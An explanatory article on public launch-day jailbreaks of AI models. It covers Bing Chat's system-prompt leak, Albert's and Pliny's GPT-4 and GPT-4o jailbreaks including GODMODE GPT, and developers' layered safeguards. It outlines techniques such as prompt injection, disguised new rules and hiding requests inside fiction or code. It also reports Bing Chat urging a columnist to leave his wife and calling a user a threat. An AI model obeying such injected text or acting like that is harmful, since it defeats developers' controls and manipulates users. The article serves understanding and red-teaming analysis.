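# Launch-Day Public Jailbreaks of Frontier AI Models

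## What a launch-day jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. A launch-day jailbreak is a public claim to have jailbroken a new model, made within hours or a few days of its release. For example, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, its most capable model at the time, at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024. VentureBeat reported that at 2:29 pm, a person using the name Pliny the Prompter posted a prompt on X that bypassed the model's restrictions. Until OpenAI patched the gap, anyone could bypass them by pasting the same text into ChatGPT.

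Pliny told VentureBeat that jailbreaking would make people realise that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors". Two years later the same poster, by then called Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within three days of its release on 9 June 2026. Anthropic replied that the post showed no jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Much of the disagreement is about what each side counts as the safeguard, and a deployed model has several.

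### What a request passes through

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. It sets the model's tone and may specify what to decline. Launch-day posts often show off a copy of this text, and Pliny's post on Fable 5 included what was allegedly that model's system prompt. Such a leak matters little for security. Anthropic treats techniques that extract the system prompt as out of scope for its safeguards, and it publishes its system prompts anyway.

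The next layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to get around this training and draw out harmful help. OpenAI also tested this layer with its other safeguards switched off, using a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the prompts were built to beat earlier models. Astra's attack success rate on the cybersecurity prompts, meaning the share of attempts that obtain the blocked output, was therefore 8.5%.

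Developers use classifiers partly to catch that remainder. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. For Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to scan every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content. Whatever it flags goes to a second model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while another check runs.

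These systems cover only certain subjects, so they would not block a rude song lyric, for example. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. Within those subjects, Anthropic sets the classifiers to block a good deal that is probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Because of it, a prompt can get past a classifier without producing anything dangerous.

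When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice, which is called a fallback. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Fallbacks make screenshots harder to interpret, because a screenshot of a Fable 5 session can show an answer that Fable 5 did not write.

The last layer of safeguards works after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to closer review, sometimes by a person, and may then restrict or ban them. These measures can't take back an answer, but they make further misuse harder.

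Both companies rely on the layers failing independently. Suppose refusal training stops 90 attacks in 100 and the classifiers also stop 90 in 100. If the failures are independent, one attack in 100 gets past both, but if every attack that gets past one also gets past the other, ten do. OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. Anthropic used the same idea in its reply to Pliny. It said the method in the post coaxed the model into continuing after it had declined, which is a known weakness of nearly all language models and does not disable classifiers that run outside the model.

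That argument is good only for the subjects the classifiers cover, and only while the layers are independent, which is not always the case. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found one technique that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including multi-step tasks. The technique took six hours to develop.

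The argument is even weaker for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users run it on their own machines, without the developer's classifier unless they install one. There is no account to ban, and nothing prevents users from removing the model's refusals through further training.

### Narrow, universal, and why the difference matters

AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, meaning one technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which reaches the safety margin or somewhat beyond it, but not the core harms the classifiers are meant to block. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work leading AISI's red team, Xander Davies distinguished universal jailbreaks from cases where a model once said something toxic. He said a universal jailbreak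 is like "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information".

Developers care about the distinction because of their threat models, which describe who might misuse a model, for what, and with what harm. OpenAI's threat model for biology and chemistry includes a novice trying to produce a known pathogen. OpenAI reasons that a novice would probably need repeated, tailored help with one failed step after another, so it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer of safeguards than about persistent probing. Its worst cases for cybersecurity include self-spreading attack code against widely used software and a break-in to the international financial system with losses in the billions. A screenshot of one forbidden paragraph is far less serious than either, although it may be the first sign of a technique that would enable more serious misuse.

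The other idea is uplift, which is how much a model helps someone do harm beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic compares models with sources such as internet search engines. A model can flagrantly break its own rules and provide no uplift if the forbidden answer is already in a library book. An answer that looks dull in a screenshot, such as a correct diagnosis of why an experiment failed, can provide a great deal of uplift.

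### What developers do before release

Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses, and developers now do a lot of it before launch. OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks against Astra, tried systematic variations on them, and ran automated searches for new ones. One measured part of this testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the model under attack. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. The searches found new techniques that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI added mitigations for those.

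Outsiders take part too. Four private firms attacked Astra through a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. Anthropic ran a bug bounty on Fable 5, offering payment for reported flaws. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk.

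Governments also test models for jailbreaks. In one collaboration, AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which OpenAI used to fix product engineering, enforcement and classifiers. The testing can involve brute force. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team sending thousands of automated questions and prompts to an unnamed model after it initially refused, until it complied. On launch day, Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief initial testing window. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's finding, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

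Much of this ends up in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and safety tests at release. A launch-day post usually can't refute the card, because the developer never promised in it that nobody would jailbreak the model. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "endemic" to AI models and thinks it likely that some universal ones exist for any model of this type. Anthropic considers full robustness probably impossible. Both companies say they aim to make a serious jailbreak take a lot of effort to find. Anthropic also aims to make it slow enough to use that the company can step in before anyone uses it at scale.

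The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also gives the best evidence that hardening safeguards has some effect. The expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government described this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

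### What changes on the day

Far more people try to jailbreak a model once it is released, so even a safeguard that rarely fails can be broken within hours. In one of its tests, OpenAI gives an attacker a budget of *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of withstanding them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that yields to one attempt in 10,000 on average has a 99% chance of withstanding 100 attempts, a 37% chance of withstanding 10,000, and about one chance in 22,000 of withstanding 100,000. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers copy whatever nearly worked, which improves their chances, while the developer patches the safeguards and bans users, which reduces them.

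Members of the public have less access than professional testers. OpenAI's internal testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, while someone on X sees only a reply or a block. But a public jailbreak has a lower standard to meet. OpenAI assessed its four outside firms' findings by whether a technique unlocked behaviour its policies block, and then by how much it degraded the model's abilities, since some jailbreaks leave a model too impaired to be useful. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met these criteria. Someone posting on launch day needs only one striking answer, so "outside experts found no qualifying jailbreak" and "jailbroken in hours" can both be true of the same model.

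People trying to jailbreak a new model can also start from known jailbreaks. 0DIN, a security company, tests every new model against its whole catalogue of them as soon as the model ships.

### How an episode usually runs

After a developer launches a model, someone claims on X or a company blog to have jailbroken it, typically with screenshots and sometimes with the prompt. Trade publications report the claim, often within a day or two, and ask the developer for comment. The developer may patch the gap, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or dispute that there was a jailbreak, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It may also do both or say nothing.

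Some people who post jailbreaks, such as Pliny, have a following and are already known for earlier ones. Security companies also post jailbreaks, and can mention their products when they do. For example, 0DIN's article on Fable 5 recommends systematic testing with tools like its own scanner. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the firm NeuralTrust announced a jailbreak within 24 hours and another firm, SPLX, called the raw model "nearly unusable for enterprise", according to a SecurityWeek report quoted in Slashdot's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' For Enterprise*. The rest are ordinary users. Some gather in groups like the one Pliny started on the chat platform Discord, where members share techniques and set each other challenges, and many more try prompts that others have published.

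A jailbreak claim may be false, whoever posts it. A screenshot does not show which model wrote the text, how many attempts came before it, or whether the answer is correct. Anthropic examined Pliny's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. However, Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs.

Even if the claim holds up, a jailbreak posted four hours after launch does not by itself show that the model was poorly hardened before release. Those four hours are the time between the launch announcement and the post, whereas AISI measures hours of expert work. A jailbreak may appear within an afternoon because the safeguards were thin, because thousands of people were trying, or because an old technique needed two words changed.

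AISI cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request, even in AISI's own results, may not indicate risk, because compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Similarly, Anthropic described the answers that Fable 5 did give Pliny as general information already available in public sources. That is a claim about uplift, and someone with the relevant expertise can check it against the answers without access to Anthropic's logs.

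## Bing Chat and GPT-4 in early 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine that included Bing Chat, a chatbot that used OpenAI technology. Only a limited group of early testers had access to the chatbot. The next day, Stanford University student Kevin Liu got it to print its system prompt, which contained its code name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose that name.

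### The leaked rules

Liu used prompt injection, which means writing a message that a model follows in place of its developer's instructions. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) explains that this can work because a chatbot of this kind processes the whole conversation as a single document and predicts how it continues. The developer's instructions are the opening lines of that document, so users can ask about them just as they can ask about any other part of it.

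Most of the rules were mundane. Bing Chat had to give informative answers, respect the copyright in books and song lyrics, and decline to tell jokes that could hurt a group of people. Willison (2023), a programmer's blog, recorded more rules on 9 February, including a ban on writing jokes, poems or code for influential politicians. Bing Chat was to tell anyone who asked for the rules that they were "confidential and permanent".

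At first, nobody outside the two companies could tell whether the text was real. People can forge screenshots, and even a genuine screenshot may show something the model made up. A list of rules for a search chatbot is easy to invent. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* (2023) raised the possibility at the time that the model had made up the text. Some readers also found a date in the text odd. Liu replied that Bing Chat seemed to recite similar text consistently. That was some evidence that the text was real, but a model can also repeat the same invention whenever someone asks the same question.

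On Thursday another university student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same list with a different form of prompt injection. This made it much less likely that the model had invented the rules, because it would have had to invent the same ones in response to a different request. Bing Chat could still, in principle, have found Liu's text on the web by Thursday and repeated it. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company's account of its safety work, explains that the system passes top search results to the model along with the user's message. Von Hagen could also have seen Liu's text, so his screenshot alone could not rule out a forgery.

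On 14 February, six days after Liu's extraction, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that the text was genuine and called it "part of an evolving list of controls". This settled the question, because Microsoft could check the text against the original and had no obvious reason to vouch for a fake. Pliny's screenshots of Fable 5 had no such confirmation, and Anthropic disputed them.

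By Friday 10 February, Liu's original prompt had stopped working. Liu told Ars Technica that he doubted Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a content filter. He then used a different method to get the rules again.

### Leaks, jailbreaks and strange conversations

The leak was a jailbreak only in the narrow sense that the model printed rules Microsoft had told it to keep confidential. Such a leak does little harm by itself, because someone who has read the rule against hurtful jokes still has to bypass the safeguards to get Bing Chat to tell one.

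Bing Chat became notorious for a different kind of conversation. In The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), the columnist Kevin Roose described a long exchange in which the chatbot produced fantasies about hacking and misinformation. It then declared its love for Roose, "out of nowhere" by his account, and urged him to leave his wife. In this case, the chatbot departed from the behaviour Microsoft wanted without being asked to.

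It was hard to separate provoked from unprovoked behaviour. According to GeekWire, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* the night before Roose's column. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the questions. Microsoft thought most users would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting. But the Associated Press found that Bing responded defensively after only a handful of questions about its past mistakes.

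Press coverage often failed to distinguish between jailbreaks, leaks and odd behaviour. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) attributed Microsoft's new limits to a flurry of incidents in which people had made the chatbot "emotional", got internal information out of it, or confused it. The categories also overlapped in the events themselves. On 14 February von Hagen posted a hostile reply in which Bing Chat described him as a threat because he had published its rules. The reply was odd behaviour concerning a leak, but it disclosed no further rules and did not fulfil a forbidden request. The technology newsletter Stratechery (2023) reported that its writer could not reproduce other users' strange conversations with the same prompts until he asked the chatbot about von Hagen.

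### Five turns per session

On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing Chat to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation so it could no longer confuse the model. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

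These limits addressed the odd behaviour in long conversations. They could not have prevented the leak, because Liu needed only a short request, and they would not stop a jailbreak that fits into one message. They might hinder a jailbreak that builds up over many messages, but Microsoft did not give that as a reason. Microsoft's April 2023 account of its safety work lists the turn limits as a remedy for "conversational drift". Microsoft deals with misuse separately, through classifiers that can withhold a reply and instructions in the system prompt. The Associated Press's experience suggests that even a five-turn limit may not have prevented every defensive reply.

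The limits drew a backlash on social media, and Microsoft soon began to loosen them. It first raised them to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Huculak (2023), in *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, dates the next three increases to 8 March (10 per session and 120 per day), 14 March (15 and 150) and 27 March (20 and 200). On 1 June Microsoft raised the limits to 30 and 300, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported. Sessions could then be twice as long as the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. Presumably the company had become more confident in the model, or more tolerant of the occasional strange reply.

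### What OpenAI said about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The new Bing already ran on it, so Microsoft's early testers had by then been using GPT-4 through Bing for five weeks.

OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack it that month. More than 50 experts from fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk took part. OpenAI used their findings to collect new training data, including data to improve the model's refusals when users asked how to make dangerous chemicals.

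For GPT-4's refusal training, people wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as a reward signal for GPT-4. The result was still brittle on harmful requests and too cautious on some harmless ones, such as when an early version declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes.

OpenAI therefore added an automatic grader, which was GPT-4 itself with a written rubric. The grader sorted each answer into categories such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests it knew were harmful and for not refusing those it knew were safe. OpenAI also had people try to get around the refusals, and trained the model on the results.

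OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content in its internal evaluations. This reduction is relative, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 such requests in 100, GPT-4 would have answered nine. On a public set of text snippets that tend to draw toxic continuations, GPT-3.5 produced toxic output 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 did so 0.73% of the time.

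Neither number measures resistance to a person who reads the refusal and tries another prompt. The numbers also depend on how hard the prompts are. Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported a safe-answer rate of 99% on a standard set of disallowed requests and 85% on a more challenging set.

OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that jailbreaks still existed, and pointed to an example in the system card. For this reason, it also monitored use. Classifiers and human reviewers looked for content that broke the rules, and OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly asked for such content.

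### Albert's jailbreaks

Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, ran a website called Jailbreak Chat, where people shared jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. After GPT-4 came out, Albert tried all of the site's roughly 70 jailbreaks on it. The day after the release, he wrote in *Report #4* of his newsletter that only seven still worked well. Most of the others could get GPT-4 to swear or make mildly offensive jokes but failed on requests such as instructions for building a weapon.

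Albert had thought OpenAI's 82% was far too high, but now considered it about right. The two results are not really comparable, because OpenAI counted requests, while Albert counted techniques and used his own judgement of quality. But Albert wanted the jailbreaks to work, so his finding that most of them failed is more credible.

On 16 March, two days after GPT-4's release, Albert posted a new jailbreak that got the model to give instructions for hacking someone's computer. He said it bypassed the filters "every time", which amounts to claiming a universal jailbreak, but one example cannot establish that. The post drew over 1.4 million views and many new subscribers to his newsletter. VentureBeat dated the discovery to one day after launch in its headline, possibly because Albert told the site that he had taken about a day to work out the idea and implement it.

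He added two more jailbreaks on 18 March. Most of the methods people posted that spring hid a forbidden request inside another task, such as a coding problem or a piece of fiction.

Alex Polyakov, chief executive of the security company Adversa, was also quick, getting inappropriate remarks and phishing emails from GPT-4 in a couple of hours, according to SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*. Those hours were his working time, not the time since the release. Getting answers about weapons took a little longer. By 8 April, a user of Jailbreak Chat had sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4 to explain how to make a crude incendiary weapon, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*.

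Later changes in GPT-4's responses are some evidence that the March jailbreaks were real. Albert credited the idea for his first jailbreak to Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, who shared several prompts with Vice. Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* relies on Kumar's word for what the prompts had originally produced. When its reporters ran them a week after receiving them, some of the harmful material no longer appeared. GPT-4 now answered a prompt about overdosing with advice on overcoming addiction. Another reply still opened with the hostile claim Kumar had asked for but ended with a plea for tolerance. Kumar said that hate speech against minorities had become harder to obtain. OpenAI did not comment, but it seems to have patched the jailbreaks, which it would have had little reason to do if they had never worked.

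OpenAI's public response was friendly. Greg Brockman, its president, wrote on the day of Albert's post that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models, and that it was considering a bounty programme. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they did so. The spokesperson also said that users who kept submitting prompts that violated its policies risked a ban.

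### How much hardening there was

The six months of safety work on GPT-4 clearly had an effect. Nine in ten of the jailbreaks on Albert's site no longer worked well, and Kumar agreed that some prompts had become harder to use. The improvement was mostly against known techniques, and a student with a new idea needed about a day to get past the safeguards. OpenAI saw the same pattern when it tested Astra in 2026.

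The technique may not have been new to OpenAI. Albert wrote in *Report #5*, the newsletter he sent the following week, that Kumar had tried to contact the company about it weeks before the post of 16 March (Albert, 2023). Vice dates Kumar's GPT-4 jailbreak to less than two days after the release. These accounts can both be true if Kumar first found the technique on an earlier model and then adapted it. In that case, the two days between the release and Albert's post are a poor measure of how long the discovery took, and OpenAI had missed a chance to fix the weakness before launch. Albert did not report his own jailbreaks to OpenAI before publishing them. He argued that the company already knew of many such weaknesses, and that they were far less serious than a flaw exposing users' data.

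Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on OpenAI's red team for GPT-4, wrote after the release that he was increasingly concerned that red-teaming was "far from sufficient".

It is harder to judge how well Microsoft had hardened Bing Chat. Microsoft says that a team of experts red-teamed the product in numerous rounds before the preview, and that it also tested GPT-4 jointly with OpenAI. The Decoder doubted that the testing had been extensive and noted reports that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching too early. Microsoft's account dates from two months after the launch and does not show which of the safeguards it lists were in place on the first day.

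The testing seems to have missed how people would use the chatbot. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people chatting with Bing for entertainment, and some sessions lasted two hours. A possible warning came on 23 November 2022, when a user in India posted hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum. Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, based on earlier models that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

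Both companies treated the public as part of the test. Microsoft wrote that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab", and Brockman's remark about red-teaming made the same point. This approach was reasonable while failures usually led to an embarrassing conversation or some poor hacking advice. Albert himself told VentureBeat that people were exaggerating the risks of the then-current GPT-4 models. Brockman expected the stakes to rise a lot over time, and developers have since added classifiers to their most capable models that can stop a dangerous answer while the model is still generating it.

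## GPT-4o in 2024 and the rewards of being first

Pliny's GPT-4o prompt, posted just under four hours after the model's launch on 13 May 2024, dictated an odd format for the reply. VentureBeat mentioned explicit lyrics and attempts to diagnose patients from X-ray images as examples of what it unlocked. Neither is close to the misuse developers worry about most. Explicit lyrics might embarrass OpenAI, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone who trusted it, but plenty of people would want a model that at least tried. Pliny counts songs and medical analysis among the benefits of jailbreaking.

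Pliny told VentureBeat that they had started jailbreaking AI models about nine months earlier and had never jailbroken anything else before. VentureBeat dates Pliny's Discord group to May 2023, a few months before Pliny's stated start, so one of the dates is probably wrong.

Pliny listed GPT-4o among the easiest models to jailbreak, along with Google's gemini-pro and Anthropic's Haiku. The hardest were models that accepted only voice input, and chatbots such as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot, whose strict filters wiped the whole conversation. Copilot, formerly Bing Chat, ran on OpenAI's models, so its filter probably caused much of the extra difficulty. If so, the four hours reflect both Pliny's skill and how little protection GPT-4o had beyond its refusal training.

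OpenAI patched the gap, but Pliny claimed that no developer had ever fully patched any of these jailbreaks, and that a supposedly blocked prompt would work again after a few retries or a couple of changed words. Both accounts can be true, since a developer can block one prompt without fixing the weakness it exploits. Pliny's next project gives the claim some support, because GPT-4o still had no reliable defence 16 days after its release.

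### GODMODE GPT

On 29 May 2024 Pliny published "GODMODE GPT" on OpenAI's website. It was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with standing instructions and can share. Pliny put a jailbreak into those instructions, so visitors could use it without having to find a prompt on X and paste it in.

Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) reported that the chatbot bypassed all its restrictions, although Pliny had promised only to get around "most guardrails". Pliny's screenshots showed the chatbot swearing and giving instructions for making methamphetamine and napalm. The technology site Futurism tried it while it was still up, and according to BGR, it helped Futurism's reporters with a drug recipe and hot-wiring a car.

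Futurism's test makes this one of the better-documented jailbreaks. For a few hours, anyone could check the claim on the real service instead of relying on screenshots. The test showed that GPT-4o would answer, but not that its answers were correct.

OpenAI removed the custom GPT within hours. By then it had gone "moderately viral" on X, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reported that OpenAI had not responded to Futurism's questions. But BGR quotes OpenAI telling Futurism that it was aware of the GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies".

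OpenAI confirmed that the page had broken its rules and did not dispute that the jailbreak worked. BGR's writer felt certain that OpenAI had also taken steps against similar instructions, which is plausible, but OpenAI's statement mentioned only the page. OpenAI could easily delete a page it hosted, but it cannot delete a prompt that someone posts on X.

BGR pointed out that anyone who wants a ChatGPT jailbreak to last should avoid sharing it, and that Pliny must have known GODMODE GPT would not last long. A jailbreak is most useful to its user while nobody else knows about it, so publishing it makes it less useful but attracts attention. In this case the trade was a good one, since the ban gave reporters a second event to cover and the screenshots stayed up in Pliny's thread.

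The developers do not seem to have penalized Pliny much either. In the VentureBeat interview, Pliny reported a "fair share of warnings" from them but no bans, and said that those who had been in touch were "quite impressed".

### GPT-4o mini

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in July 2024. It was the company's first model trained with the "instruction hierarchy", a technique that teaches a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. The technique addresses the weakness behind the Bing Chat leak.

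Pliny got past the instruction hierarchy that month. In the example Willison recorded, the system prompt told GPT-4o mini to translate English into French. Pliny's message contained text disguised as a new rule, meant to make the model write a love poem in English instead. Willison concluded that the hierarchy was clearly "not quite there yet."

Getting the model to write an English haiku was a prompt injection, and a jailbreak only in a loose sense, because the haiku was harmless and no safeguard exists to block it. The failure is still more interesting than a chatbot swearing, because companies build products on these models and use the system prompt to keep them on task. A user who can override a translation instruction may be able to override a more important one.

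One example cannot show how often the technique fails, though. According to Willison, OpenAI meant the hierarchy to help models stick more closely to the system prompt. A model that used to give in to half of jailbreak attempts and now gives in to one in 20 would fit that description, but someone who tried 20 times could still get a screenshot of a success. People who post jailbreaks have no reason to report the failed attempts.

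### How a post becomes a reputation

Most of the attention goes to whoever posts the first jailbreak of a model, because a second is barely news. Pliny's launch posts therefore follow a fixed format, with a capitalised alert that names the developer and declares the model "liberated", followed by screenshots and sometimes the prompt. The template saves time on presentation, lets regular readers recognise the post at a glance, and gives reporters on deadline the claim and the evidence in one place.

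Repeated jailbreaks also build a record more impressive than any single one. It has since grown to include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 and, on Pliny's disputed account, Claude Fable 5. Journalists introduce Pliny by this record. TIME (2025) wrote that Pliny makes models misbehave "mere hours after release". TWiT's *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025), a podcast episode with Pliny as a guest, was advertised with the question of what happens when "every major AI model gets jailbroken within days". The difference between hours and days matters for judging how well a developer prepared, but not for introducing Pliny. An unbroken record also gives the same weight to a chatbot that swears and one that provides a working weapon recipe, since each counts as one more jailbroken model.

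Many of Pliny's prompts contain a decorative dividing line with Pliny's name in it, so anyone who copies the prompt also copies the credit. In Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast interview, Pliny said that the line also helps disrupt a model's usual patterns. Pliny argued that the more developers train their models against these prompts, the more firmly the models learn the signature, and reported that the line had turned up in WhatsApp messages unrelated to the prompt. This could happen if a model had seen the line often enough in its training data, and it would publicize Pliny's name.

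Pliny also collects the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub under the name Libertas. By August 2025, the collection had more than 10,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks and so measure interest rather than use. At the end of that month, TIME reported that Pliny had over 100,000 followers on X.

The Discord group had about 40,000 members when Latent Space published its interview in December 2025. One of the hosts wondered how many of them were just reading. Pliny's collaborator, a hacker who goes by John V, said that several AI security start-ups scrape the group's messages to build their own products. If that is right, some of the commercial value of the group's work goes to companies that don't post there under their own names.

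These numbers measure the audience a poster can bring to the next launch, not how many people went on to misuse a model. Albert's GPT-4 post spread widely although he was only a student with a newsletter. But a poster who starts with 100,000 followers has a much better chance of being noticed first, even if someone less well known found a jailbreak an hour earlier.

### Paid work, grants and honours

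The attention has led to some income. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat about doing contract work, "including some red teaming". By late 2025 Pliny and John V were leading BT6, a group of 28 hackers that tests AI systems for clients. Pliny told Latent Space that getting wealthy "was never the goal" and that people had offered "a lot of temptation", but that donations and grants were welcome if they served the mission.

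The episode notes for Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describe BT6 as uninterested in any job whose data it cannot publish. John V was less strict in the interview. He said that clients often want findings kept confidential, and that the group will agree if that is the only way to get access to the newest technology. "We're open source up until we can't be", he said. The compromise is understandable, but it means that these hackers publish only part of what they find, and possibly the less serious part.

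Pliny has also turned money down. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack its new classifiers in a challenge with eight levels. By Pliny's account, people on X called for Pliny to take part, and a modified version of an old template got through about four levels, even though Anthropic had trained heavily against the original. Then a fault in the interface let Pliny pass the remaining levels by repeatedly submitting an old answer. Anthropic said it had fixed the fault and that its servers showed no winner yet. Pliny was back at the first level.

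Pliny asked what there was to gain from starting again, and whether Anthropic would publish the attacks it was collecting from unpaid volunteers. Anthropic added a bounty, which Pliny remembered as $20,000 or $30,000 and the episode notes give as $30,000. It did not agree to publish the data, so Pliny sat out the challenge. Someone interested only in money would have carried on, but Pliny also had a reputation to lose, and sitting out on principle avoided the risk of failing in public.

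The clearest honour came in August 2025, when TIME named Pliny in the "Thinkers" category of TIME100 AI, its list of the most influential people in AI. Pliny's entry opened with how quickly Pliny breaks models' safeguards. TIME also named Jared Kaplan in that category. Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic, and his job included deciding that Claude 4 needed stricter safety measures than earlier models.

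Albert's career is the best example of a jailbreaker going to work for an AI developer. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) profiled him as a 22-year-old student who saw each refusal as a puzzle to solve. On 30 June 2023, three and a half months after his GPT-4 jailbreak, Albert (2023) announced in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* that he had joined the company. A prompt engineer works out how to word instructions so that a model does what its user wants, which is close to what a jailbreaker does. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Albert now leads Claude Relations at Anthropic, helping developers build products with its models.

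Albert did not say that Anthropic hired him because of the jailbreaks. He had a computer science degree and, according to AI Engineer, had worked as a software engineer at Google. But his jailbreak website publicly demonstrated a skill that few people could show at the time. This single early case is weak evidence about the prospects of somebody who posts a jailbreak today. Very few of the many people who have posted jailbreaks have become well known for it.

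### Pliny's reasons

Pliny gives partly personal reasons for jailbreaking. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something", Pliny told VentureBeat, describing a new jailbreak as a personal victory over the researchers and resources on the other side. Albert similarly compared jailbreaking to a video game. Launch day suits people with this motive because the model is new and its release attracts wide attention.

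Pliny's political reason is freedom of information and speech. Pliny told Latent Space that as people do more of their thinking with AI models, the freedom of the model will be reflected in the freedom of the person using it. On this view, a refusal is closer to censorship than to a safety feature. Pliny also suggested to VentureBeat that removing the "chains" now would make a later conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

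Another argument is that safeguards don't work. Pliny told Latent Space that defenders are "fighting against infinity", because every new feature gives attackers another way in and defenders have to anticipate all of them. Any experienced attacker who meets a strong safeguard will switch to another model. Pliny also thinks that safeguards make models less capable and less creative, and that companies that care less about safeguards get better benchmark results for the size of their models.

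The point about switching is fair when several models are equally good at a task, but much weaker when only the newest model can do it, which is when a launch-day jailbreak would matter most. It also assumes a skilled attacker, while OpenAI is partly concerned about novices. Companies differ in their data, computing power and methods, so comparing their benchmark results can't isolate the effect of their safeguards.

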